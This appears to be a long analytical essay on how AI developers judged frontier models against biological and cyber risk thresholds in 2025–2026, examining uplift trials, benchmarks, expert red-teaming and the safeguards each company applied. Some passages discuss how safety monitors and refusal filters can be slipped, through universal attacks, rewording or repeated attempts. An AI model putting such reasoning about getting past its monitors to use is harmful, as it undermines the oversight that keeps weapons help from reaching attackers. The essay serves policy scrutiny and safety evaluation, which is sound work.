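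The study isn't evidence for or against the High classification, which concerns the model without safeguards. A finding of no uplift from the safeguarded product could mean either that the model had little to offer or that it refused to help. The evidence for the classification includes no similar trial of the helpful-only version. Anthropic's planning trial, though flawed, did measure uplift with the safeguards removed. In June OpenAI had said it was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks, which would be closer to what the definition requires.

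### Why o3 stayed below the threshold

OpenAI applied much the same tests to o3 in April and ChatGPT agent in July, got much the same scores, and reached different verdicts.

In April a helpful-only version of o3 with web access scored 43% on the open-ended protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42%. In July OpenAI published a lower score for the same version, because it had done more to stop the model finding answers online. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, although it was the only model that ever appeared to beat the median expert on this test.

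Some critics thought OpenAI had been too slow to designate a model as High capability, since it had never explained why o3 was safe to leave below the threshold. Outside testing gives them some support. SecureBio ran a harder version of its virology test for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and o3 scored 42.0%, compared with 22.6% for human experts answering questions in their own specialities. Stein-Perlman objected to Anthropic's reason for clearing Claude Sonnet 4, which was that it was weaker than Opus 4. That objection applies here too, and OpenAI's case is harder to check because it had published fewer concrete thresholds than Anthropic.

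The case for treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in July rests mainly on SecureBio's findings about searching and stacking. Those differences from o3 are real, and they matter more for a whole project than another point on a multiple-choice test. But o3 could also browse the web, and OpenAI itself called the improvement incremental.

I'd put more weight on the safeguards having become ready.

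In April OpenAI wrote that it was intensifying its work on safeguards. By June it had put early versions into o3 and other current models, and it used the experience to improve its automated systems and human review. When ChatGPT agent arrived, the company could apply the safeguards for High without delaying the release for long. The practical difference between the two models was therefore smaller than their labels suggest, since o3 already had some of the same protection. This is an inference from the timing, and OpenAI's stated reason remains the cumulative one.

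In July, OpenAI changed the basis for its claim that its product was safe. In April it had written that its models' limitations gave it confidence in releasing them, but for ChatGPT agent it had to show that its protections would work. It trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. One automated monitor picks out biological content in all traffic, and a second checks whether that content is dangerous. Staff can ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

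On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Heidecke had told Axios in June that even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would not be good enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". The 84% figure covers one layer on the hardest cases, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show how much OpenAI was relying on the layers working together. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of the system, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release.

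### The reaction to the July decision

Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for classifying the model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". She also asked how well the safeguards would resist attack, how quickly OpenAI could catch misuse, and how it would vet the researchers who were to get a less restricted version.

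OpenAI's staff defended the decision mostly against people who doubt that chatbots add to the danger. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, rejected the view that models only provide what a search engine would find, writing that this "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (quoted in Nolan, 2025). He argued that the materials for a biological weapon are easier to get than those for a nuclear one, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, he said, ChatGPT agent could narrow the gap in knowledge.

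Barak's claim goes further than the published evidence. ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage over o3 was in searching the literature for answers that a patient person could in principle have found. Doing days of searching in minutes may well be meaningful help, but only a trial with novices could show how much it helps them. Ho and Berg's doubts about capability tests also applied to OpenAI's. Barak's other argument is stronger because it requires only a plausible risk. He conceded that OpenAI couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but called releasing it without protections "deeply irresponsible".

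OpenAI's High classification was a precaution, but Nolan presented it as a finding, telling readers it meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of that. Its later announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, still describes ChatGPT agent as the first model the company "treated as" High.

### GPT-5: the same verdict for a different reason

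On 7 August, three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology too. It described the decision in nearly the same words as before but gave a different reason. OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability, and that the company was applying the safeguards primarily to prepare for future updates, which might be more capable.

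In July, OpenAI argued that small improvements might have taken ChatGPT agent past the High threshold. In August, it applied the label to GPT-5 mainly because of models it had not yet built. That is a reasonable policy for a company that expects its models to keep improving, but it makes the label less informative. The label can now mean that the current model may be dangerous or that the next one may be, and in the second case readers learn little about GPT-5 itself.

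The test results suggest that GPT-5 hardly improved on OpenAI's earlier models in biology. ChatGPT agent still had the highest score on the open-ended protocol questions, and o3 had the highest on the tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI added a test of 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had written from their own experience and that are not available online. GPT-5 scored highest, but only one percentage point above o3. OpenAI did state an indicative threshold for this test: 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 PhD experts.

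SecureBio compared helpful-only versions of the two models on four sets of questions:

| SecureBio benchmark | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, text-only questions | 40.6% ± 2.5% | 40.4% ± 2.9% |
| Human pathogens | 42.9% ± 2.6% | 46.0% ± 2.2% |
| Molecular biology | 48.2% ± 1.9% | 41.1% ± 1.3% |
| Very hard biology questions | 46.6% ± 2.6% | 47.3% ± 3.1% |

GPT-5 is clearly ahead of o3 only in molecular biology. SecureBio also found the two models broadly similar in manual probing. It's hard to see from these numbers why GPT-5 should be above the High threshold in August if o3 was below it in April, and OpenAI didn't claim that GPT-5 had crossed it.

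SecureBio's practical tasks show the gap between GPT-5's performance on individual steps and on end-to-end work. GPT-5 scored 0.975 out of 1 on a routine DNA design exercise, but 0.579 when the design also had to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. It scored 0.15 on programming a laboratory robot, below the human score of 0.22, and SecureBio judged this to be partial support for automating the work from start to finish. With the safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in these tasks.

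### gpt-oss: a model OpenAI judged below High

By contrast, OpenAI judged gpt-oss, which it also released in August 2025, to be below High in biology. Anyone can download the model's weights and run it on their own computers.

The monitors, bans and human reviewers that protect ChatGPT agent work only while OpenAI runs the model itself, so they can't protect a model whose weights have been released. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by tying testing to the kind of access users will have. When OpenAI plans to release the weights, the framework calls for fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples) to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it, including by changing it.

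OpenAI could release ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without settling whether they had High capability in biology because it had safeguards to apply in the meantime. It had no equivalent safeguards for gpt-oss. Since a model with High capability needs effective safeguards before release, OpenAI had to conclude that gpt-oss was below the threshold before releasing it. That conclusion needs stronger evidence than a lack of definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold.

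The cumulative argument makes such a claim harder to support. If a series of models can cross the threshold in small steps without anyone noticing, a developer can confidently clear a weaker model only if it knows roughly where the threshold is. OpenAI had described o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 all as on or near the cusp, which leaves the threshold vague. A model much less capable than o3 would still be fairly safe to clear. For a model close to o3's capability, the reasoning that put ChatGPT agent under High safeguards would count against releasing the weights.

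## Google DeepMind: an alert threshold reached, a critical level not

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think six days before OpenAI released GPT-5. This version of Gemini works on several possible answers in parallel before it replies. The company's conclusion about biology was then much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but in November, unlike them, it ruled out that the critical capability level (CCL) had been reached.

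### An alarm, then a judgement

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the policy in force that summer, splits the decision into two stages. First, the company runs "early warning evaluations" regularly on its most powerful models and also on any model that looks like an exceptional jump over its predecessors, such as Deep Think. If a model reaches the alert threshold on these tests, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL, with help from experts where needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but it can include holding back the model's release, or even its further development, if the available safeguards aren't good enough.

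The distance between the two marks is deliberate. Call the CCL *T*, and let *g* be the most that capability could grow before the next round of tests. The alert threshold *A* then belongs at

*A* = *T* − *g*

If today's model is below *A*, anything the company builds before the next round of tests should still be below *T*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the distance between *A* and *T* a "safety buffer". "Below the alert threshold" is therefore a stronger claim than "below the CCL", because it also covers models the company hasn't built yet.

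Under this design, it is normal for a model to reach the alert threshold and then be found to be below the CCL, because the threshold must be reached early to leave time to prepare. Whether the November reversal was justified depends on the evidence behind it, since a reversal is not suspicious in itself.

In biology, though, neither *A* nor *T* is a number. The CCL that applied in August described a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses), making that actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. Someone has to judge what counts as "significantly" and "substantially", and Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had set its levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm.

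### What the August tests found

The multiple-choice results were the easiest to compare. Google DeepMind used an earlier version of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, three parts of LAB-Bench, and the biology and chemistry questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and averaged the results, so that a model could not gain by favoring one position, such as the second option. Deep Think scored higher than the best previous Gemini model on every benchmark. But the company did not name a score that would count as reaching the alert threshold, and it considers such questions a weak signal.

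Written questions tested the real concern more directly. Each covered one short step of a longer harmful project, and they ranged from questions a beginner might ask to ones only a specialist with a doctorate and years of experience could answer. Specialists judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those earlier models gave to the same prompts, and sometimes more accurate. Some were precise and realistic enough to be potentially usable, but its answers did not consistently or completely guide a user through all the key bottleneck steps.

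The company didn't report whether Deep Think failed at the same bottleneck every time, or only on some attempts, when asking again might help.

The company then brought in eight internal and seven external experts for red-teaming, in which specialists play the part of an attacker. They worked through scenarios chosen partly because earlier tests had raised concerns there, and considered everything a low-resourced attacker would need. Google DeepMind then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. They estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. This judgement and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons the company concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

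The alert was therefore based mostly on the opinions of 15 experts. They were well qualified, but they were estimating what an attacker could do, whereas Anthropic had participants use Claude and graded their plans. The experts also disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which makes their estimates of uplift hard to combine, because the same ratio can mean a small or a large gain depending on that baseline. The published summary includes neither the individual estimates nor their spread.

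Independent groups, which the company did not name, also tested the model using their own methods. They had generally concluded that earlier Gemini models could not turn knowledge into usable, error-free instructions from start to finish. Deep Think planned better, and its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on, but they varied and occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors matter more here than in most settings because the CCL concerned low-resourced attackers, who would be the least likely to spot them. These results were still interim when the model went on sale, and the company said testing would continue.

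All this evidence pointed to the same gap that Anthropic and OpenAI had found between models' performance on component tasks and on end-to-end tasks. Google DeepMind summarised the evidence as showing uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys", and its entry for the Critical Capability Level (CCL) read "More evaluation needed".

### Safeguards while the question was open

Because the company could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, it largely followed its policy for models that had. It prepared a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Filters and training stopped the model from giving dangerous answers, and usage limits slowed attempts to extract them. An automated system searched past conversations for signs of misuse and passed suspicious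 ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists. The company could then close the user's account.

Google DeepMind argued that building such a weapon would take a long time and many exchanges with the model, giving the monitors many chances to notice. The arithmetic favours the defender this time. If each of 30 dangerous exchanges had an independent 10% chance of being flagged, the chance of catching at least one would be

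1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The weak point is the assumption of independence, because an attacker who found a way of phrasing requests that the monitors missed would probably get all 30 past them.

To protect the model's weights at the biology CCL, the policy recommended security matching level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The company's systems already met that level, so it needed no new security work. Anthropic, by contrast, had to bring in a new security standard when it activated ASL-3.

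### One sentence in November

In August, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL). It resolved this in a single sentence of its report on Gemini 3 Pro, writing that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met".

Readers can't tell from this sentence when the company did the further analysis, whether it tested the model again or reread the old results, or whether the outside groups whose findings had been interim in August agreed with its conclusion. It is also unclear which version of the biology CCL the model did not meet, since the company had reworded that CCL in September.

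Several things could have led to the new verdict, some more reassuring than others. The outside groups may have finished their tests and found that Deep Think reliably failed at a crucial step, which would be evidence about the model. The company may also have drawn on early results from an external laboratory trial with novices, which it considered when assessing Gemini 3 Pro, although the Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro. But if the verdict changed because the CCL was reworded, it reflects no new evidence about Deep Think.

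The order of the sentences slightly favours an explanation based on evidence, though the wording is too brief to settle the point. The company doesn't mention its updated framework until the next sentence, which is about Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have judged Deep Think by the old definition. But in the same report it describes a new assessment method that focuses more directly on expected real-world harm, and it doesn't say whether it applied that method to Deep Think.

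### Gemini 3 Pro: better scores, less alarm

Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench, most notably on the DNA cloning questions, where Deep Think had been the best previous model. On SecureBio's virology test, its score was not significantly different from its predecessors'. By these measures, it was at least as capable as the model that had reached the alert threshold in August.

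The more detailed tests gave less cause for concern. On the written questions, Gemini 3 Pro was generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web, and its answers consistently lacked the detail that someone with limited or moderate resources would need to act on them. Outside testers found that it might save technically trained users time. For people with less training, it was of minimal use and sometimes worse than having no model.

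For the red-teaming, Google DeepMind divided each scenario into stages and wrote a short summary of what someone could find for each stage using only the internet. The experts then tried to get something better out of the model and found minimal uplift. In biology, the uplift was largely time saved, because the model gathered public information efficiently but did not supply correct multi-step pathways or enough practical detail.

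In August, experts comparing Deep Think with web searches had seen *substantial* uplift in some parts of the process. The change may come partly from the method. Giving every expert the same written baseline for each stage is an improvement on asking each of them to imagine what a web search would turn up. But a written baseline could also make the model look less useful than it is. In a summary of what is on the internet, the right answer has already been picked out from the wrong ones, and a novice might never find or recognise it. A model that only repeats public information could therefore still help a novice considerably.

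Saving an attacker time can raise the chance of success by allowing more attempts. For example, someone with a year who needs ten weeks per attempt, with a 10% chance of success each time, can make five attempts and has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model halved the time per attempt, the person could make ten attempts, and the chance would rise to 65%. But if only two of the ten weeks go on reading and planning, and the model halves just those two, each attempt takes nine weeks. The person still has time for only five, and the chance stays at 41%. Google DeepMind concluded that the time saved would not add to expected harm on a severe scale. That is plausible if most of the work happens in the laboratory, but the company published no estimate of how much time the model saved or at which stages.

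The company ran its full set of tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then did limited extra testing on the final version and saw no reason to repeat the whole assessment. It concluded that the model had reached neither the CCL nor the alert threshold.

In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached in August. A model at least as capable as Deep Think should reach it too, unless the threshold has moved or the August judgement was too high. Google DeepMind attributes the result for Gemini 3 Pro to an updated framework that is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement of the update, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that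 call for the strictest governance. The November verdict therefore does not show that Gemini 3 Pro knew less about dangerous biology than Deep Think did.

The difference may also reflect how much computation the models used. Deep Think's strength came from spending much more computation on each answer, and the November report includes no biology results for Gemini 3 Pro in a mode of that kind.

### The verdicts of 2026

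In February 2026 the company filled that gap by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, and again found the model below the alert threshold for biology. But where it had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable", it now wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro could provide "highly accurate and actionable information". The newer model stayed below the CCL because it still failed to offer novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. If that description is right, the verdict depends heavily on a few stages, and a model that could give such instructions for them would reach the CCL without improving anywhere else.

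In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) made two changes. It added a "tracked capability level" beneath the CCL, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. It also allowed the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still distant from the CCL. Moving the alert threshold (*A* in the formula above) closer to *T* is justified if capability is growing more slowly between tests than the company had assumed, because the alert then came too early. Unless the company published its reason, outsiders could not tell whether it had moved the threshold on those grounds or because models kept reaching it.

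Later that year the company assessed Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line of models, and found that it reached no tracked or critical level in any domain. The company did not repeat the full assessment for the next model in the line, which had no meaningful new capabilities compared with 3.7 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's model page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

Google DeepMind did not loosen its safeguards when its verdicts became less severe. It kept them for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a precaution. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that the company added stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* again mentions recently strengthened safeguards.

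### Can anyone check the reversal?

The obvious objection is that nobody outside the company can check the reversal, because there are no new scores for Deep Think. Critics of Anthropic's decision to clear Claude Sonnet 4 could at least argue from that model's published scores and marks. By late July 2026, the only full safety report that Google DeepMind listed on its website was the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which covers the reversal in one sentence.

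The problem extends to the tests that the company did describe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro were anonymous. He argued that if the company had named them, they could at least have confirmed the basic facts and that they were not alarmed at the time of release. There were also signs of thinner reporting before Deep Think. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in July. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the biological and chemical reporting as moderately detailed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and highly detailed for Claude Opus 4.

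In August Google DeepMind said it was withholding the details of its threat models, the scenarios it thinks an attacker might follow, to prevent misuse. This is a serious reason, because a list of the steps where attackers usually get stuck, with notes on which ones a model can help with, would be useful to an attacker. The company's policy also allows for commercial confidentiality. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), it says it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, subject to considerations about proprietary and sensitive material. It may also consider telling other outside organisations.

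That commitment applies only when a model has reached a CCL. Google DeepMind has not committed to disclosing anything when it judges that a model has not reached one, even though wrongly judging this is more dangerous than the opposite mistake.

Preventing misuse is a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, but it doesn't explain why the company left out whether it used the old or the new definition, how many experts took part in the later analysis, and whether the outside testers agreed with it, since those details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

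Google DeepMind did not remove protections after reaching its new verdict, which limits the harm if the November analysis was wrong. Users of later Gemini models still faced the filters and monitoring that the company had introduced when it was unsure. The missing evidence would matter much more if the company cited the verdict as grounds for removing those safeguards or for releasing the weights of a comparable model.

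## Amazon, xAI and Meta: no threshold reported crossed, or a threshold of another kind

Amazon, xAI and Meta also published safety frameworks in 2025, and none reported that year that a model had crossed a threshold. Amazon tested its most capable model and judged it below the threshold. xAI found that its model beat human experts on biology tests, but its threshold was based on something other than capability. Meta tied its top threshold to whole threat scenarios and published little about how its Llama 4 models compared with that threshold.

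### Amazon: a verdict without a passing score

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) sets out Amazon's case for releasing the model. Under Amazon's framework, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public tools and research and enables "a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Help with only one stage of that process would therefore not cross the threshold.

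Amazon ran four component tests and compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. In BioLP-bench, the last test in the table, a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain it in its own words.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | 82% | 84% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, chemistry | 63% | 66% |
| Faulty laboratory protocols, multiple choice | 34% | 48% |
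| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% |

Nova Premier improved most on the two tests closest to laboratory work. Amazon did not say what score on any of the four tests would have counted as reaching the threshold.

An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then gave the model 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. The model refused 17%, partly deflected another 18% and answered the rest. Three specialists scored the 78 answers, which averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

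That is a fair description of accurate but incomplete answers. It doesn't establish that the model was below the threshold, because Amazon reported no test of whether a non-expert could fill the gaps. Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods and write that the model stayed within the thresholds on tasks such as "executing end-to-end weaponisation workflows". But the only human test in biology they describe is this grading of written answers, which they call limited and exploratory. Google DeepMind got similarly uneven answers from its model in August and could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold.

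The second problem is that the refusals show Nemesys tested the model with at least some safeguards on, so about a third of the prompts reveal little about what it could do. The safeguards were also too weak to support the verdict. The model answered 78 questions, including 44 that the specialists had marked as ones it should definitely refuse. Amazon's team reports this as a 61% failure rate, presumably because the specialists had marked 72 prompts in all.

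The cyber tests have a similar flaw. Nova Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but did not consistently solve more of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it produced a working attack. In others, Amazon's team thought the model probably failed to finish because of its safety training, not a lack of knowledge. If so, the similar scores are evidence about the safeguards and only weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

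METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Amazon's tests of whether Nova Premier could automate AI research. It judged the model below that threshold but advised Amazon to repeat some tests with the safeguards off. METR reached the same verdict on a later model in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Neither review covered biology.

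Anyone with access to Nova Premier could rerun the public benchmarks. But Amazon didn't publish the 120 prompts, the individual ratings or the result that would have changed its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

### xAI: a limit on answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time. The results followed on 20 August in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

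xAI removed the model's safeguards for its capability tests. On BioLP-bench, Grok 4 scored 47% through the developer interface and 44% in the consumer product, against 38.4% for human experts. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, it scored 60% and 71%, against 22.1% for experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern.

The virology comparison is inexact because the experts' 22.1% comes from the full test, which includes images, while xAI used only the text questions. On SecureBio's text-only questions, GPT-5 and o3 had scored about 40%. Either Grok 4 was far ahead of both models, or xAI asked the questions in an easier format. xAI doesn't describe the format it used.

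xAI published only component tests in biology. It reported no test of a whole biological project and no trial with human participants. In cybersecurity, it cited outside testing in which Grok 4 performed below a human professional at end-to-end attacks, but it did not name the testers or give the scores. Overall, it concluded that Grok 4, with its safeguards, presented a low risk.

A model can outscore virologists and still get that verdict because xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025), dated the same day as the model card, sets no level of biological capability that would require stronger safeguards. xAI's criterion for deployment is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from a set of biology and chemistry questions it developed with SecureBio. This measures refusals and filters, so Grok could become much better at biology without coming any closer to the limit.

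xAI's earlier *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, set limits on benchmark scores. Its example for the virology test was 15%, though the best models had already reached 35.4%. xAI probably meant this as a limit on Grok's score with safeguards on, since a limit on underlying ability would have ruled out existing models. If so, the August limit also applied with safeguards on but used a different test.

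A good argument for regulating answers is that an attacker can use only what the deployed model provides. xAI also responded to its biology scores much as the companies that made precautionary designations did. It worked with specialists from SecureBio, RAND and others to identify five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and put filters on all its products to block detailed help with those steps.

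But a fixed answer rate takes no account of how much each answer is worth. One answer in 20 from a weak model may be useless, while the same leak from an expert-level model may not be. The limit also offers limited protection against a persistent user. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and in 60 attempts it would be about 95%. Repetition wouldn't help if the filters blocked the same question every time, though rewording might. xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards, an omission that AI Lab Watch criticised in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

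xAI also didn't say whether Grok 4 had met the limit, as the same critique noted. The model card gives answer rates of 0% to 1%, but for a broad set of requests about serious crimes. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave 7% for the model's thinking version and 5% for its non-thinking version on a general refusal test. Those figures are for the underlying model, and the test isn't the one in the framework, so they don't show a breach. xAI separately reported how often its input filter missed restricted biology requests, which is closer to what the limit covers.

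xAI publishes Grok's consumer system prompts, and outsiders can check what Grok refuses. But they can't repeat the test that determines whether xAI may deploy a model, because the question set is internal.

In December 2025 xAI issued a successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (xAI, 2025), which it updated in June 2026 (xAI, 2026). Both versions still sort model behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The biology tests xAI lists for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, again include the virology test and multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

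### Meta: a threshold on whole scenarios

Meta, the owner of Facebook, starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome it describes threat scenarios that could lead there. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls this an outcome-based threshold. Meta has three levels:

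| Level | What the model does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release |
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Release |

A model reaches the critical level only if it would uniquely enable a whole scenario. It could reach the high level by helping substantially with key tasks, so strong results on the right parts of a scenario could still keep it from release. Even a whole scenario covers only an essential part of the path to a catastrophe.

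Meta calls its first round of capability tests an "absence validation test". For each scenario, it identifies the capabilities a model would need, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology, and checks whether the model has all of them at a sufficient level. If the model falls short on any, Meta continues training and monitoring it. If it has them all, Meta tests whether it could enable the scenario. The first-round tests work much like Anthropic's rule-out evaluations, except that Meta sets no numerical cutoffs. It argues that the science can't yet support them and leaves the judgement to experts and senior staff.

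The word "uniquely" makes Meta's critical level very hard to reach. Meta defines the word to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies each released a model that would let an attacker carry out the scenario, neither model would uniquely enable it, because the attacker could use the other. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that it was unclear how to interpret the word.

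Competition also affects the high level, because the control group in Meta's uplift studies may use existing AI models. If an attacker had a 2% chance of success with web search, 6% with rival models and 7% with Meta's new model, the new model would give 3.5-fold uplift over web search but less than 1.2-fold over rival models. OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines, the tools of 2021 and 2023 respectively, which don't rise as rival models improve.

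A critical rating might not be final either. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and could lower the model's rating to high. That makes sense if the original scenario left out a real obstacle, but it also lets Meta revise the test after a model has failed it.

Meta published no comparable set of biological results when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card's passage on critical risks, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, describes red-teaming with specialists and names weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as priorities, but includes no scores and no rating on Meta's scale. Meta had argued that releasing a model's weights lets outsiders assess it. Outsiders could test Llama 4, but they couldn't check Meta's reasoning because the company withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios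 and the full list of enabling capabilities.

A year later Meta published biology scores for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, as a comparison in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. They can be set beside those of Nova Premier and Grok 4, although the companies ran the tests in different ways:

| Test | Human experts | Nova Premier | Grok 4, developer interface | Llama 4 Maverick |
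|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | About 60%, on some of the questions | 84% | 87% | 85.9% |
| BioLP-bench | 38.4% | 23% | 47% | Not reported |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% | Not reported | 60%, text questions only | 26.1% |

All three models beat the experts by similar margins on the multiple-choice knowledge questions, so that test barely distinguishes them. Llama 4 Maverick also scored about four points above the expert virologists. This is weak evidence of danger, but anyone could download the model's weights, and Meta gave users no such figure when it released the model.

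### Meta's new threshold in 2026

Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 under a revised policy, according to Fortune (2026). The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, replacing the old policy's "uniquely enable". Meta now also assigns a risk level before applying safeguards and promises a report with each frontier release.

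Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. After adding refusals and monitoring, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and kept the model available.

Much of the evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta and outside specialists chose as likely bottlenecks. Meta counted a model's answers to a task as at least "possibly enabling" if they earned half the available points on average. Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational ones. (Meta's text gives 53% for the biological tasks, which is impossible with 16 tasks; its chart shows 8.)

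The best of the open-weight models Meta tested reached the mark on 8, 9 and 12 tasks. Under the 2025 wording, Meta would have struggled to argue that a scenario depended on Muse Spark when a downloadable model gave similar help. The new wording let Meta rate Muse Spark by what the model could contribute.

These tasks are closer to the real obstacles than general knowledge questions are, but Meta tested each one separately, so the high rating didn't require a model to complete a connected project. Meta left critical failures out of the results because its experts disagreed about how to define them, so an answer could earn half the points and still contain an error that would ruin the work. The leading open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. Meta also ran the tests without tools or internet access, which probably made the scores too low.

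Outsiders can now see far more of Meta's evidence, but they can't download Muse Spark's weights as they could Llama 4's, and Meta keeps the bottleneck tasks confidential.

Meta changed its verdict on cybersecurity within three months. In April, Muse Spark scored 65.4% on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and 0.0% on CyScenarioBench, which requires complete multi-step attacks. Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, also found that the model could handle single techniques but not yet full scenarios.

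By July, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the updated model scored 92.9% on Cybench and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, an end-to-end test. Meta could no longer rule out high risk, although the CyScenarioBench score had hardly changed. Meta had also begun offering the model to outside developers, who could build their own tools around it, and its risk assessment took this wider access into account.

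## How the developers read the same gap in cybersecurity

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each interpreted the gap between component and end-to-end performance differently in biology and in cybersecurity. In the summer of 2025, each company assessed one model for both risks and published the two verdicts together. Both models had failed at the hardest or most complete tasks in both domains. Neither company ruled out that its model had reached the biological threshold, but both placed their models below the cyber threshold.

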